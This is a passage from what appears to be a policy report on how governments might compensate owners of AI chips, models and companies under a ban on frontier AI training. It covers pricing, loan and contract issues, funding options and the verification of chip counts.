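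The Chinese figure includes the rest of the server and may reflect scarcity under export controls. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that published figures for used chips are asking prices, which vary with condition and sales channel. Figures for the older A100 range from a Reddit commenter's $2,000–4,000 to about $7,800 for a refurbished card. Barkr, a trading firm, publishes an index that tracks the same models over time. The index was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024, but part of its data is private, and Barkr has an interest in the result because it trades chips. A government would get better price data by requiring dealers to report completed sales for a year.

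**Rental income** has more public data, because cloud companies post their rates. But Spheron found H100 rents from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour for identical hardware, depending on the provider and the terms. Published figures for changes in rent also conflict. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, released figures from the data company Ornn in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, and that rents for all the models were 9% to 143% above what a six-year schedule would predict. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives the rises as 143% for the H200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Its highest and lowest figures match the gaps in the other report, so its figures are probably those gaps, misreported as price rises.

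Other trackers also show H100 rents rising in 2026, by roughly 35% to 50%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), using data from Silicon Data, shows the hourly rent rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August.

The oldest chips have lost value, however. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found that the median posted rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. The median for the middle group, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Some of these changes come from models entering and leaving the listings.

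A buyback scheme could use a published index such as the one in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines posted rates with surveys of contract prices and limits the jumps that occur when the mix of providers changes. The government would have to audit the index first, since billions of dollars would depend on it.

Suppose an H100 rents out for 70% of the year, or 6,132 hours, and has two years left. The rent also covers the building, power and staff. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a very large AI data centre, so 60% of the rent is a fair guess at what the hardware earns. At January's rent of about $1.90, and 10% interest, the chip is worth

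0.6 × 1.90 × 6,132 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1²) ≈ $12,100.

At August's rent of about $2.90, the chip's value works out to $18,500. Its value rose by half in seven months even as it aged, which is why the period chosen for prices matters a lot.

**The loss left after permitted use** is a chip's value before the ban minus what it can still earn under the rules. This is the right basis for compensating owners who keep their chips, but nobody can observe those earnings until the ban takes effect. A government could pay an advance, as the Dutch did, and settle the rest after observing a year of rents under the new rules.

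The loss could be large or small. A ban would move chips from training to running models all at once, creating the kind of glut that CITP Blog describes. But use of existing models was climbing quickly in 2026, and buyers who had been short of chips might take up most of the extra capacity.

When a government takes chips outright, American courts normally award market value. If it paid only depreciated cost for a B200 worth 158% of its launch price, the owner would probably sue and might well win. The most workable combination seems to be paying average sale prices for surrendered chips, lost rental value for chips that owners keep, and depreciated cost for models that rarely sell.

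### Step 4: Calculate the payment

Suppose a company bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, three years before the reference date. The scheme depreciates chips evenly over five years, so each chip is now worth two-fifths of its purchase price, or $12,000, and the whole cluster is worth $1.2 billion.

If the government takes the chips, it owes the full $1.2 billion. If owners can keep the chips for permitted uses worth $8,000 a chip, they lose $4,000 a chip, or $400 million in total. A 15% deduction, copied from the Dutch mink scheme, cuts these payments to $1.02 billion and $340 million. The table shows how much the results depend on the price basis.

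| Value before the ban | Per chip | Full buyout | Less 15% | Loss after permitted use | Less 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year life | $12,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.02 billion | $400 million | $340 million |
| Six-year life | $15,000 | $1.5 billion | $1.28 billion | $700 million | $595 million |
| Three-year life | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Resale price | $17,500 | $1.75 billion | $1.49 billion | $950 million | $808 million |

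The three-year row is absurd because it values a chip at zero when its permitted uses alone are worth $8,000. The error comes from using an accounting value for the period before the ban and a market value for the period after. Both values have to be calculated on the same basis, or the scheme will sometimes show no loss when the owner has had one.

A full buyout costs three times as much up front as paying for the loss, but the government gets the chips. If it could lease them for monitored uses worth $8,000 each, it would recover $800 million, leaving the same net cost of $400 million before any deduction. The extra money is wasted only if the government destroys the chips or can't find users for them.

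The deduction also costs owners more if they give up their chips. In the main example, an owner loses $180 million under a full buyout and $60 million if they keep the hardware. This difference would encourage owners to accept monitoring. The United States could apply the deduction only to payments it had no duty to make.

### Step 5: Estimate the total bill

The earlier figure of $625 billion priced every chip sold by the end of 2025 as a new H100. The table gives a better estimate based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assuming the chips last five years. The sales figures come from Epoch AI up to October 2025 and from Fortune for the latest quarter. The amount for November 2025 to April 2026 assumes that sales grew steadily in between.

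| Period of sale | Sales | Average age in July 2026 | Share of value left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022–Jan 2023 | $15 billion | 4 years | 20% | $3 billion |
| Feb 2023–Jan 2024 | $48 billion | 3 years | 40% | $19 billion |
| Feb 2024–Jan 2025 | $115 billion | 2 years | 60% | $69 billion |
| Feb–Oct 2025 | $131 billion | 1.1 years | 78% | $102 billion |
| Nov 2025–Apr 2026 | $135 billion (assumed) | 6 months | 90% | $122 billion |
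| May–Jul 2026 | $89 billion | 6 weeks | 98% | $87 billion |
| Total | about $533 billion | | | about $400 billion |

The useful life matters less here than in the single-cluster example because most of the hardware is new. A three-year life gives about $320 billion, and a six-year life gives about $425 billion.

These totals leave out chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google pays less for its own chips than it would pay for Nvidia's, so they are worth less than their share of computing capacity suggests. Adding a guessed 25% for all the other makers brings the world total to between $400 billion and $530 billion. The estimate includes Nvidia's networking equipment but leaves out buildings and server parts from other companies. It also does not account for chips that have already failed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates are a small share.

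| What governments pay for | World | United States, at 72% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip, at 2026 market prices | about $830 billion | about $600 billion |
| Every chip, at depreciated cost | $400–530 billion | $290–380 billion |
| Every chip, at depreciated cost less 15% | $340–450 billion | $245–325 billion |
| Only the loss after permitted use, less 15% | $115–150 billion | $80–110 billion |

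The market-price row values hardware sold since February 2025 at 158% of its cost and older hardware at 60%, roughly what a used H100 fetches. Nobody could sell the whole stock at those prices, so the row's total is an upper limit for budgeting rather than a forecast. The last row assumes that every owner loses a third of each chip's value, as in the example above. If a chip were worth $11,000 in permitted uses instead of $8,000, that row's total would fall by three-quarters.

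Delaying a buyback makes it more expensive. At the sales rate of mid-2026, new Nvidia hardware adds $89 billion a quarter while existing hardware loses about $27 billion in value, so the total cost grows by about $60 billion a quarter. The five largest owners would collect about $350 billion of a $500 billion payout.

### Destroying chips, moving them or limiting their use

Destruction is the only option that still works if inspections later break down. It is also the most wasteful, because it eliminates the chips' permitted uses, worth $800 million in the example cluster. Destroying many chips would raise the rental price of the remaining chips, so the government should set its buyback prices before it destroys any.

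Moving small clusters to monitored sites costs much less. Owners could keep using their chips remotely, so their main loss would be the time offline. At 2026 rents, a month offline would cost an owner $1,000 to $1,500 per H100, or up to $750,000 for a cluster of 500. The government could reasonably pay for that loss, along with transport and any extra charge for space at the new site. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

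Large data centres could stay where they are, under limits on speed or connections. This costs taxpayers least if the permitted uses are valuable. But if inspectors can't verify how the chips are used and the owner has to switch them off, the chips earn nothing and lose value every month. The owner should then be able to demand a full buyout after a set period, perhaps six months. Without that right, a government could avoid paying for chips by keeping them switched off until they were worthless.

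### Loans secured on chips

Epoch AI warns that some of the chips a government might buy are collateral for loans. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips, according to Asianet Newsable. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies in a sector that relies heavily on debt, fell sharply the same month.

The government should pay what a chip is worth, regardless of how much its owner owes. If payments covered whole loans, the most indebted owners would receive the most, and anyone who expected a ban could borrow against their chips and leave taxpayers with the debt.

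Suppose the company in the example borrowed $2.1 billion, 70% of the purchase price. If it is repaying the loan evenly over five years, it still owes $840 million. A buyout at $1.02 billion pays off the loan and leaves the owner $180 million. If the company has paid only interest, it owes the full $2.1 billion, and the buyout leaves $1.08 billion unpaid. But $900 million of that shortfall existed before the ban, since the chips were worth only $1.2 billion. The ban caused the other $180 million, through the 15% deduction.

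If the buyback payment doesn't cover the loan on the chips, the loan contract determines who bears the loss. A parent company that guaranteed the debt has to pay the rest. If the borrower is a separate company whose only assets are the chips, the lender takes the loss. A government has little reason to change this, because lenders chose how much to lend against hardware that loses value quickly. Announcing the rule in advance would also make lenders more careful.

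When the owner keeps the chips, lenders need some protection too, because a struggling company that received the whole payment could spend it and then default. In the example with regular repayments, the loan is 70% of the cluster's value before the ban. After the ban, the cluster is worth $800 million, less than the $840 million debt. If the first $280 million of the $340 million payment went to the lender, the debt would fall to $560 million, again 70% of the cluster's value, and the owner would receive $60 million.

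Customers may also have claims. TecnoAndroid reports that start-ups increasingly have to rent chips for three years and pay 30–40% of the price in advance. If such a customer can no longer train models and the government takes the chips, the owner should refund the unused part of the advance out of the buyout money, so that the owner isn't paid twice for the same years of use.

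## Paying for models and lost business

Model weights are poorly suited to a buyback because a seller can keep a copy. Even an honest seller could struggle to find every copy, because every server that runs the model has one and companies usually keep backups. Some of those servers belong to other companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude models, so deleting one completely would probably mean searching their systems too.

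Altered copies are harder to find than exact ones, because anyone with the weights can train the model a little further and get a file with different numbers and nearly the same abilities. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how governments halt dangerous activities, Perez (2026) concludes for these reasons that outsiders can't readily confirm that a model has been deleted.

A buyback could not remove models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. According to Epoch AI, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, so buying a closed model would remove about four months' worth of capability beyond what anyone can download. The government should pay nothing for a published model, because its owner has no exclusive file to sell. Owners who publish weights after the reference date should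 also lose any claim to payment, which would give companies a reason to keep their weights private while the law went through.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had used data taken illegally from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app company, ninety days to delete any models "developed in whole or in part using" the data in question. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had to delete its facial recognition models and stop using the technology in its shops for five years. Both companies had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury.

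The FTC paid none of these companies, because it was punishing them for how they had collected or used data. No regulator appears to have paid an owner to delete a model. The owner of a lawfully trained frontier model, by contrast, could demand compensation if American officials seized it. The wording of the Everalbum order would still be useful in a buyback contract, because it covers both the original model and any models derived from it.

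The orders also show that deletion achieves little if the company can rebuild the model. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argued after the Everalbum case that a large company could absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild them within weeks. A frontier model takes far more computation, but a company that kept its data, code and staff could still rebuild one unless a training ban stopped it. *Position* (2026) argues that a company that deletes wrongly acquired data but keeps the model trained on it keeps most of the benefit. A government paying for deletion would need the contract to cover both the model and the data.

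The FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. Law360, a legal news service, reports that deletion was common in privacy settlements under the former chair Lina Khan, but that a later settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas did not require it. Copyright law offers another route to deletion. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) supports court orders to destroy a model and everything derived from it only in exceptional circumstances, such as wilful and continued infringement.

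### What a payment could buy instead

A government can't be sure it has collected every copy of a model, so it may do better to pay owners for what they do with the model than for the file.

The government could pay an owner to delete a model and swear that no copies remain, on the condition that the oath is true. If it paid $1 billion in ten equal annual instalments, the schedule it used for tobacco quota, and a hidden copy turned up after the third, the owner would lose the remaining $700 million. The contract could also require the owner to repay the first $300 million. Rewarding employees who report copies would make discovery more likely. The owner would have less to lose in future payments as the instalments ran out, so the repayment clause would need to last much longer than the payments.

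**Whether a company has stopped running a model** is easier to check, at least in public, because customers notice when a service stops. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. Perez's account of the episode mentions no payment. But customers can't see whether a company still runs a withdrawn model for its own staff, so inspectors would have to check the company's chips.

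A third party, such as an agency, could hold a model's weights during a pause and return them afterwards, paying the owner something like rent. Similarly, an American court can impound infringing copies while a copyright case continues, as *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes. Custody would suit the House bill, which pauses advanced AI until a new department is ready. The agency would have to protect the weights from theft by criminals and foreign governments, and it would still need a sworn statement that the owner had kept no copy.

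**An end to further training** lets the owner keep the weights and the income from running them, so the government would pay little or nothing. Inspectors would look at chips, which they can count. This is probably the best arrangement for most models. Paying for deletion makes sense for a model that is too dangerous for anyone to run, as long as the government recognizes that the oath may reduce the number of copies without eliminating them.

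### What training costs and how long a lead lasts

The government would need a way to value the models that some owners would have to give up. Owners would probably start by claiming what they had spent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The estimate is based on the company's IPO prospectus and covers all its models together.

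The costs below are rough figures based on Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train each model. They cover only the final training run and assume that a developer rents H100s at the August 2026 price of about $2.90 an hour and gets 40% of their rated speed. The score is from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Release | Computation (FLOP) | Cost of final run at 2026 rents | Score |
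|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | about $1 billion | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | about $130 million | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about $12 million | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about $20 million | 149.7 |

DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Experiments and failed runs could add several times the cost of the final run. A company that copies known methods avoids many of those experiments and failures.

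This money buys a developer only a short lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A government that took two months to value the leading model would probably finish after another had overtaken it.

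An AI company can lose first place without immediately losing customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic's models fell behind in the third quarter of 2026, yet its revenue grew by more than 45% that quarter.

### Four values for one model

A hypothetical company has a single model, eight months old at the reference date. It spent $130 million on the final training run and $870 million on the experiments and failed attempts before it. The model brings in $500 million a month, and without a ban that income would halve every four months as rivals caught up.

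| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $130 million + $870 million | $1 billion |
| Replacement cost | Final run for an equal model at the reference date | $20 million |
| Expected income | 66% of about $3.1 billion in future revenue | $2.1 billion |
| Company's market value | 18.5 × $6 billion in annual revenue | $111 billion |

The 66% is the share of revenue Anthropic had left in the first half of 2026 after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. The 18.5 multiple comes from Anthropic's listing in November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $81 billion.

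The highest value is more than 5,000 times the lowest. Replacement cost is low because methods have improved since the company trained its model. Investors raise the market value by paying for future models, which a ban would prevent the company from building, so market value is a poor guide to what the existing model is worth.

Expected income is closest to what the owner would lose by surrendering the model, but the ban itself would change that income. If nobody could train a better model, this one would stop falling behind. If revenue held steady at $500 million a month, the owner would keep $330 million a month after costs and earn more than $2.1 billion in under seven months. Few owners would sell voluntarily at the pre-ban value, and an owner allowed to keep running the model might need no compensation. Other developers' existing models would still compete with it, so its income could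 still fall, though probably more slowly than without the ban.

### The last training run before a ban

The compensation method also affects what companies do while a ban is under discussion. Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion training run. The model would earn $1.2 billion without a ban, and the company sees an even chance that a ban will force it to surrender the model before it earns anything.

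| What the government would pay | Average return on the run | Worth starting? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 million | No |
| Replacement cost ($130 million for a new model) | $665 million | No |
| Training cost | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| Expected income | $1.2 billion | Yes |

Both of the higher payments would reward a last-minute training run. A payment based on expected income would be larger if the model were good, but a company would get a refund of its training costs even if the model failed, so the refund gives it less reason to be careful. The company could also inflate the refund by renting chips from a related company at a high price. A payment based on the value of a large company would depend much less on one more run.

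The government could remove most of this incentive by paying only for computation that a company used before a reference date. Cloud bills and chip logs could show when a run took place. The date would have to be early, because a company that saw a ban coming a year ahead could otherwise finish a run in time to be paid for it.

### Permission to train

A tobacco quota kept other people out of the market, so its owner could rent or sell it. A company's freedom to train AI models keeps nobody out, so no one would pay to acquire it. Any advantage the company has comes from its chips, staff and methods. If a government paid separately for the lost freedom, it would probably be paying for some of those things twice.

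Copying the tobacco formula, with its fixed rate per pound of past quota, would also give odd results. At any rate per FLOP, xAI would receive about 50 times as much for Grok 4 as DeepSeek would for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek's model scored higher. A farmer with a bigger quota had more to lose when it ended, but a developer that used more computation may just have had less efficient methods. The computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are also only outsiders' guesses.

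A ban could create something much closer to a quota if a government later licensed a few developers to train above the ceiling. The licences would be scarce, and investors would soon put a price on them. Withdrawing them could then lead to a buyout like the one Congress faced over tobacco quotas in 2004. The government could avoid this by issuing short licences that holders can't sell and that state that holders have no right to payment when they end.

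### Cloud contracts and customers

AI companies have promised to rent far more computing capacity than they use today. Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's named deals at $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel or would owe regardless of use. The higher total includes deals whose final cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. A ban would affect the suppliers in four of these contracts very differently.

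| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI's chips | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

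Renting chips would stay lawful under a training ban, so Anthropic would probably still owe Amazon and Google their minimum payments, and they would lose little as long as Anthropic could pay. SpaceX could lose its tenant within months. If the government compensated both Anthropic for unused capacity and Amazon for lost business, it would pay twice for the same chips. It should make one payment per contract, to whichever side bears the loss, minus what the chips can earn from other customers. If the tenant could have ended the contract anyway, the payment should cover only the notice period.

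A ban might even improve an AI company's finances for a while. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million while spending at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. If it had stopped training, kept its customers and sold the spare capacity, it could have made a profit of several billion dollars. It told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so it might have sold much of that capacity. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive. A ban would ease that pressure if every developer obeyed, but increase it if foreign rivals kept training.

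Customers would mostly have weak claims, because the two international drafts would let them keep using existing models and nobody had promised them better ones. If the government withdrew a model already on sale, customers should at least get back any advance payments. The amounts at stake are growing quickly, however. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and that existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year.

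A temporary pause can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company with large fixed commitments could also fail during a pause, so paying it rent for the paused months might not cover its loss.

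### Severance and retraining

Compensating staff would cost much less than compensating their employers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and many of them would still have work if existing models stayed in service. Scher and colleagues count 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. Even giving all of them two years' pay, at an illustrative $500,000 a year, would cost a government $5 billion, about a third of 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing. But much of these employees' wealth is in company shares, which severance wouldn't replace.

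The Dutch mink scheme paid farms part of what they owed dismissed workers, and counted only workers hired by the reference date. An AI scheme could copy both rules, but it would also have to keep skilled people out of secret or foreign projects. Monthly payments would do this better than a lump sum, because the government could stop them if a researcher joined a banned project. Retraining could prepare researchers to inspect data centres, protect stored weights or adapt existing models for medicine and industry. Most frontier researchers could find other work without help, so the retraining money might do more for data centre technicians and for contractors who prepare training data. A scheme limited to company payrolls would miss many contractors.

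### Company value or a capped formula

Investors have the largest potential claims. Anthropic's estimated value was $965 billion in May 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, the latter more than 150 times the cost of the tobacco buyout. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, but that included its rocket and satellite businesses, so a government compensating investors for the company's value would have to decide how much of that value came from AI.

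Share prices also move too fast to settle the question. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November 2026 and reached $122.18 on 3 December, when the company was worth about $1.63 trillion. The lower price implies a value of about $985 billion, so moving the reference date by eight days would have changed the bill by about $645 billion. Once a ban looked likely, the price would also depend on what investors expected the government to pay, so the government would be using its own promise as evidence of value.

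A company's market value includes assets its owners would keep after a ban, such as cash. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A government that paid full market value and left that money in the company would be compensating owners for money they hadn't lost. A much lower measure of loss would be the roughly $9.4 billion of investors' money that Anthropic had used up, but this would leave out the value of the business built with it.

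A capped formula could pay for one year of lost income and apply the 15% deduction from the Dutch scheme. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year. If it kept 66% of that after the costs of serving customers and selling the service, one year's loss would be

0.85 × 0.66 × $67.8 billion ≈ $38 billion.

This is about 2.5% of the company's value at its listing. It is generous for a single year, because it doesn't subtract the research spending a company that shut down would save. The government would owe the full amount only if the company had to shut down, and much less if it could keep selling access to existing models.

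Investors would object that they paid mostly for growth beyond the first year. But anyone who bought shares at the listing had a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a bill to ban superintelligence had reached Congress two months earlier. Early investors could more plausibly say that a ban surprised them, but they also paid far less for their shares. A government has little reason to insure any of them against a risk that the company described. Ordinary savers who own the shares through pension funds deserve more sympathy, though a payment to shareholders would go mostly to much richer people.

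A government should publish its compensation formula before it accepts claims, whatever cap it chooses. Australia's states did not do this for gun dealers' lost business.

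## Funding the payments and checking that capacity is gone

Once a government knows what it owes owners, it has to raise the money and make sure the capacity it paid to remove doesn't come back. To fund earlier programmes, Australia used a one-year tax surcharge, Congress charged the tobacco companies, the Pacific fishing fleet borrowed, and the Netherlands used its ordinary budget. No government has tried any of these methods for AI, so the designs below are untested and the figures are illustrative.

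The figures are based on a total bill of $100 billion, paid in ten annual instalments of $10 billion. The total is roughly the estimated loss for American owners who keep their chips but can no longer train frontier models on them.

### Four sources of money

| Source | Who would bear the cost | What happens if the AI industry shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| One-off general levy | Income tax payers | Very little |
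| Assessment on firms that keep selling | Chip and cloud companies, and probably their customers | The rate rises for the firms that are left |
| Loan repaid by the remaining industry | Firms still operating, with taxpayers covering a default | Fees may not even cover the interest |
| Ordinary budget | All taxpayers, including later ones if the government borrows | Payments continue, but tax receipts fall too |

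**A one-off levy** doesn't depend on how the industry is doing. But Americans file roughly 160 million income tax returns a year, so raising $100 billion at once would take about $625 per return, compared with A$15 per taxpayer in Australia. That would be hard to defend when much of the money would go to companies like Google and Microsoft. The government would also have to set the levy before it knew the bill, which could be from $80 billion to $600 billion, depending on what it paid for.

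**An assessment on firms that keep selling** looks small relative to 2026 sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July, or $356 billion at an annual rate, and a $10 billion assessment would be about 2.8% of that. Revenue rose to $107.6 billion the next quarter, which lowers the share to 2.3%. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion that quarter, so it could easily afford the charge.

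Chip sales would be a much less steady source of funding than cigarette sales, because after a training ban customers could run existing models on hardware they already had.

| Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales | Charge needed to raise $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $430 billion (rate of the quarter to October 2026) | 2.3% |
| $356 billion (rate of the quarter to July 2026) | 2.8% |
| $178 billion (half the July rate) | 5.6% |
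| $36 billion (a tenth of the July rate) | 28% |

Nvidia would also have to pay its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the company's commitments to them at $390 billion, of which $203 billion is due in its next financial year.

A charge on chips in use would raise money more reliably than a charge on new sales. Raising $10 billion a year from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take an annual charge of $500 on each, just under 3% of what an H100 could earn in a year at August 2026 rental rates. But chips last only a few years, and if governments also limited production, there would be fewer left to charge each year. The government should therefore collect the money early, perhaps $20 billion a year for five years.

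If owners paid in proportion to their capacity, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity would pay most of the charge and receive most of the compensation, so they would largely be compensating themselves. Such a charge makes more sense if the government compensates only owners who lose an unusually large share of their business, such as small cloud companies that specialise in training.

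A loan would spread the cost over a longer period. At 5% interest, repaying $100 billion over 30 years would take about $6.5 billion a year, including $5 billion of interest at first. A 2% fee on Nvidia's data-centre sales at the July rate would raise $7.1 billion a year. If sales halved, the fee would raise less than $3.6 billion, too little to cover the interest, and the debt would grow, as the Pacific groundfish loan did in its early years. A 30-year loan would outlast about six generations of chips.

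Squires, Joseph and Groves (2006), in *Buybacks in Fisheries*, point out that taxpayers bear much of the risk when the government lends to an industry. The industry owes the debt collectively, so if one firm closes, the others have to cover its share. They still see an advantage in making the industry pay, because the industry then bears the cost of any expectation of future bailouts. A ban would stop all AI companies from training better models, so they would be less able than the Pacific trawlers to repay a loan out of their gains.

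**The ordinary budget** is the simplest source of funding, but a later legislature could cut the payments. Owners who feared this would ask for more money up front. Squires and colleagues cite the World Bank's view that public money can be appropriate at first to correct past policy errors, because governments had subsidised the growth of fishing fleets. The same argument would apply to AI wherever governments had subsidised data centres.

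The safest arrangement is probably for the treasury to owe the instalments under a permanent law and recover part of the cost from a charge on chips in use. Owners would then get their money even if the charge raised less than expected. Taxpayers would bear the risk of a shortfall, but they would bear most of it under a loan too.

### Instalments as a hold on conduct

Congress paid for tobacco quota over ten years but didn't make the payments depend on what farmers did afterwards. An AI scheme could stop paying any owner that broke the rules. The contract could require an owner to buy no replacement chips, stay below the training ceiling, admit inspectors and account for its remaining chips every year. It should also bind parent companies, subsidiaries and anyone who bought the business, so that an owner couldn't move the banned work to another company.

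The hold over a company weakens as the government pays each instalment. In the earlier chip example, a company surrendered 100,000 chips for $1.02 billion, paid at $102 million a year for ten years. If it had secretly kept another 10,000, they could earn about $178 million a year at August 2026 rents. After the first instalment, the company would still have $918 million to lose, more than five years of that rent, but after the seventh it would have only $306 million, less than two years' worth.

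A larger last instalment would help. If the government paid $68 million a year for nine years and $408 million in the tenth, the company would still have $544 million to lose after the seventh payment. Owners would reasonably want interest on money they had to wait for.

Penalties should also be proportionate, since a company that files its yearly count a month late shouldn't lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The government could put disputed instalments in escrow until an independent tribunal decides whether the breach was serious.

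The payments can stop deterring violations if the owner sells the contract to a bank. If the bank receives the ten payments of $102 million whatever the owner does, it might pay about $684 million for them upfront at an 8% discount rate. The owner would then lose no payments by breaking the rules.

If the owner's misconduct can still stop the payments, the bank bears the risk that a company it doesn't control will break the rules. With a 5% chance each year that the owner forfeits everything still due, the same contract is worth only about $539 million to the bank. The owner could get a better price by promising to repay the bank for any forfeited instalments. That would restore the owner's financial reason to comply as long as it had money, but a company could sell its contract, pay the cash out to shareholders and then break the rules.

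A complete ban on selling the contracts would hurt small cloud companies with loans to repay, which may need cash immediately. A compromise is to let owners sell up to half of each instalment while the rest stays tied to their conduct.

### Counting what should be there

Australia never set a target for its gun buyback, partly because nobody knew how many banned guns existed. AI chips are easier to count because a few manufacturers make nearly all of them. Squires and colleagues call proper registration a critical precondition for a fishing buyback, since it determines who is eligible. They also recommend deciding at the design stage how to measure the programme's results.

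The baseline should come from manufacturers' sales records. The government should collect these before it announces any prices, because once prices are public, a dealer could gain by backdating a sale or recording scrapped chips as working. Smugglers have reasons to falsify records even before prices are announced, so officials would also need to compare the manufacturers' figures with those of server makers, shippers and customs.

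Here is how the count might work in a hypothetical country.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to buyers, from sales records | 1,000,000 |
| Documented exports | –50,000 |
| Documented failures and scrapping | –20,000 |
| **Baseline** | **930,000** |
| Surrendered | –300,000 |
| Registered and monitored | –580,000 |
| **Gap** | **50,000 (5.4%)** |

Because officials can't trace 50,000 missing chips at once, they could draw 500 of the missing serial numbers at random and visit the last recorded buyer of each. If they found an explanation for 85%, such as scrapping without paperwork or a small owner who didn't have to register, about 7,500 chips would remain unexplained. Given the sample size, the true number would probably be between 6,000 and 9,000.

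The 7,500 missing chips would matter most if they were all in one building, where they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the House bill's ceiling, in a little over two weeks.

A percentage target isn't enough, because even 99% compliance would leave 9,300 chips missing in this example. A second target could require officials to investigate any buyer with more than about 300 unexplained H100-equivalents, since a cluster of that size would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest other ways to find hidden clusters, including monitoring electricity use, following up promptly on tips from intelligence and staff, and carrying out challenge inspections of suspected sites that their owners haven't declared.

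### Chip-tracking rules in 2026

Tracking chips electronically would make it easier to keep the count up to date. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from being diverted to countries such as China.

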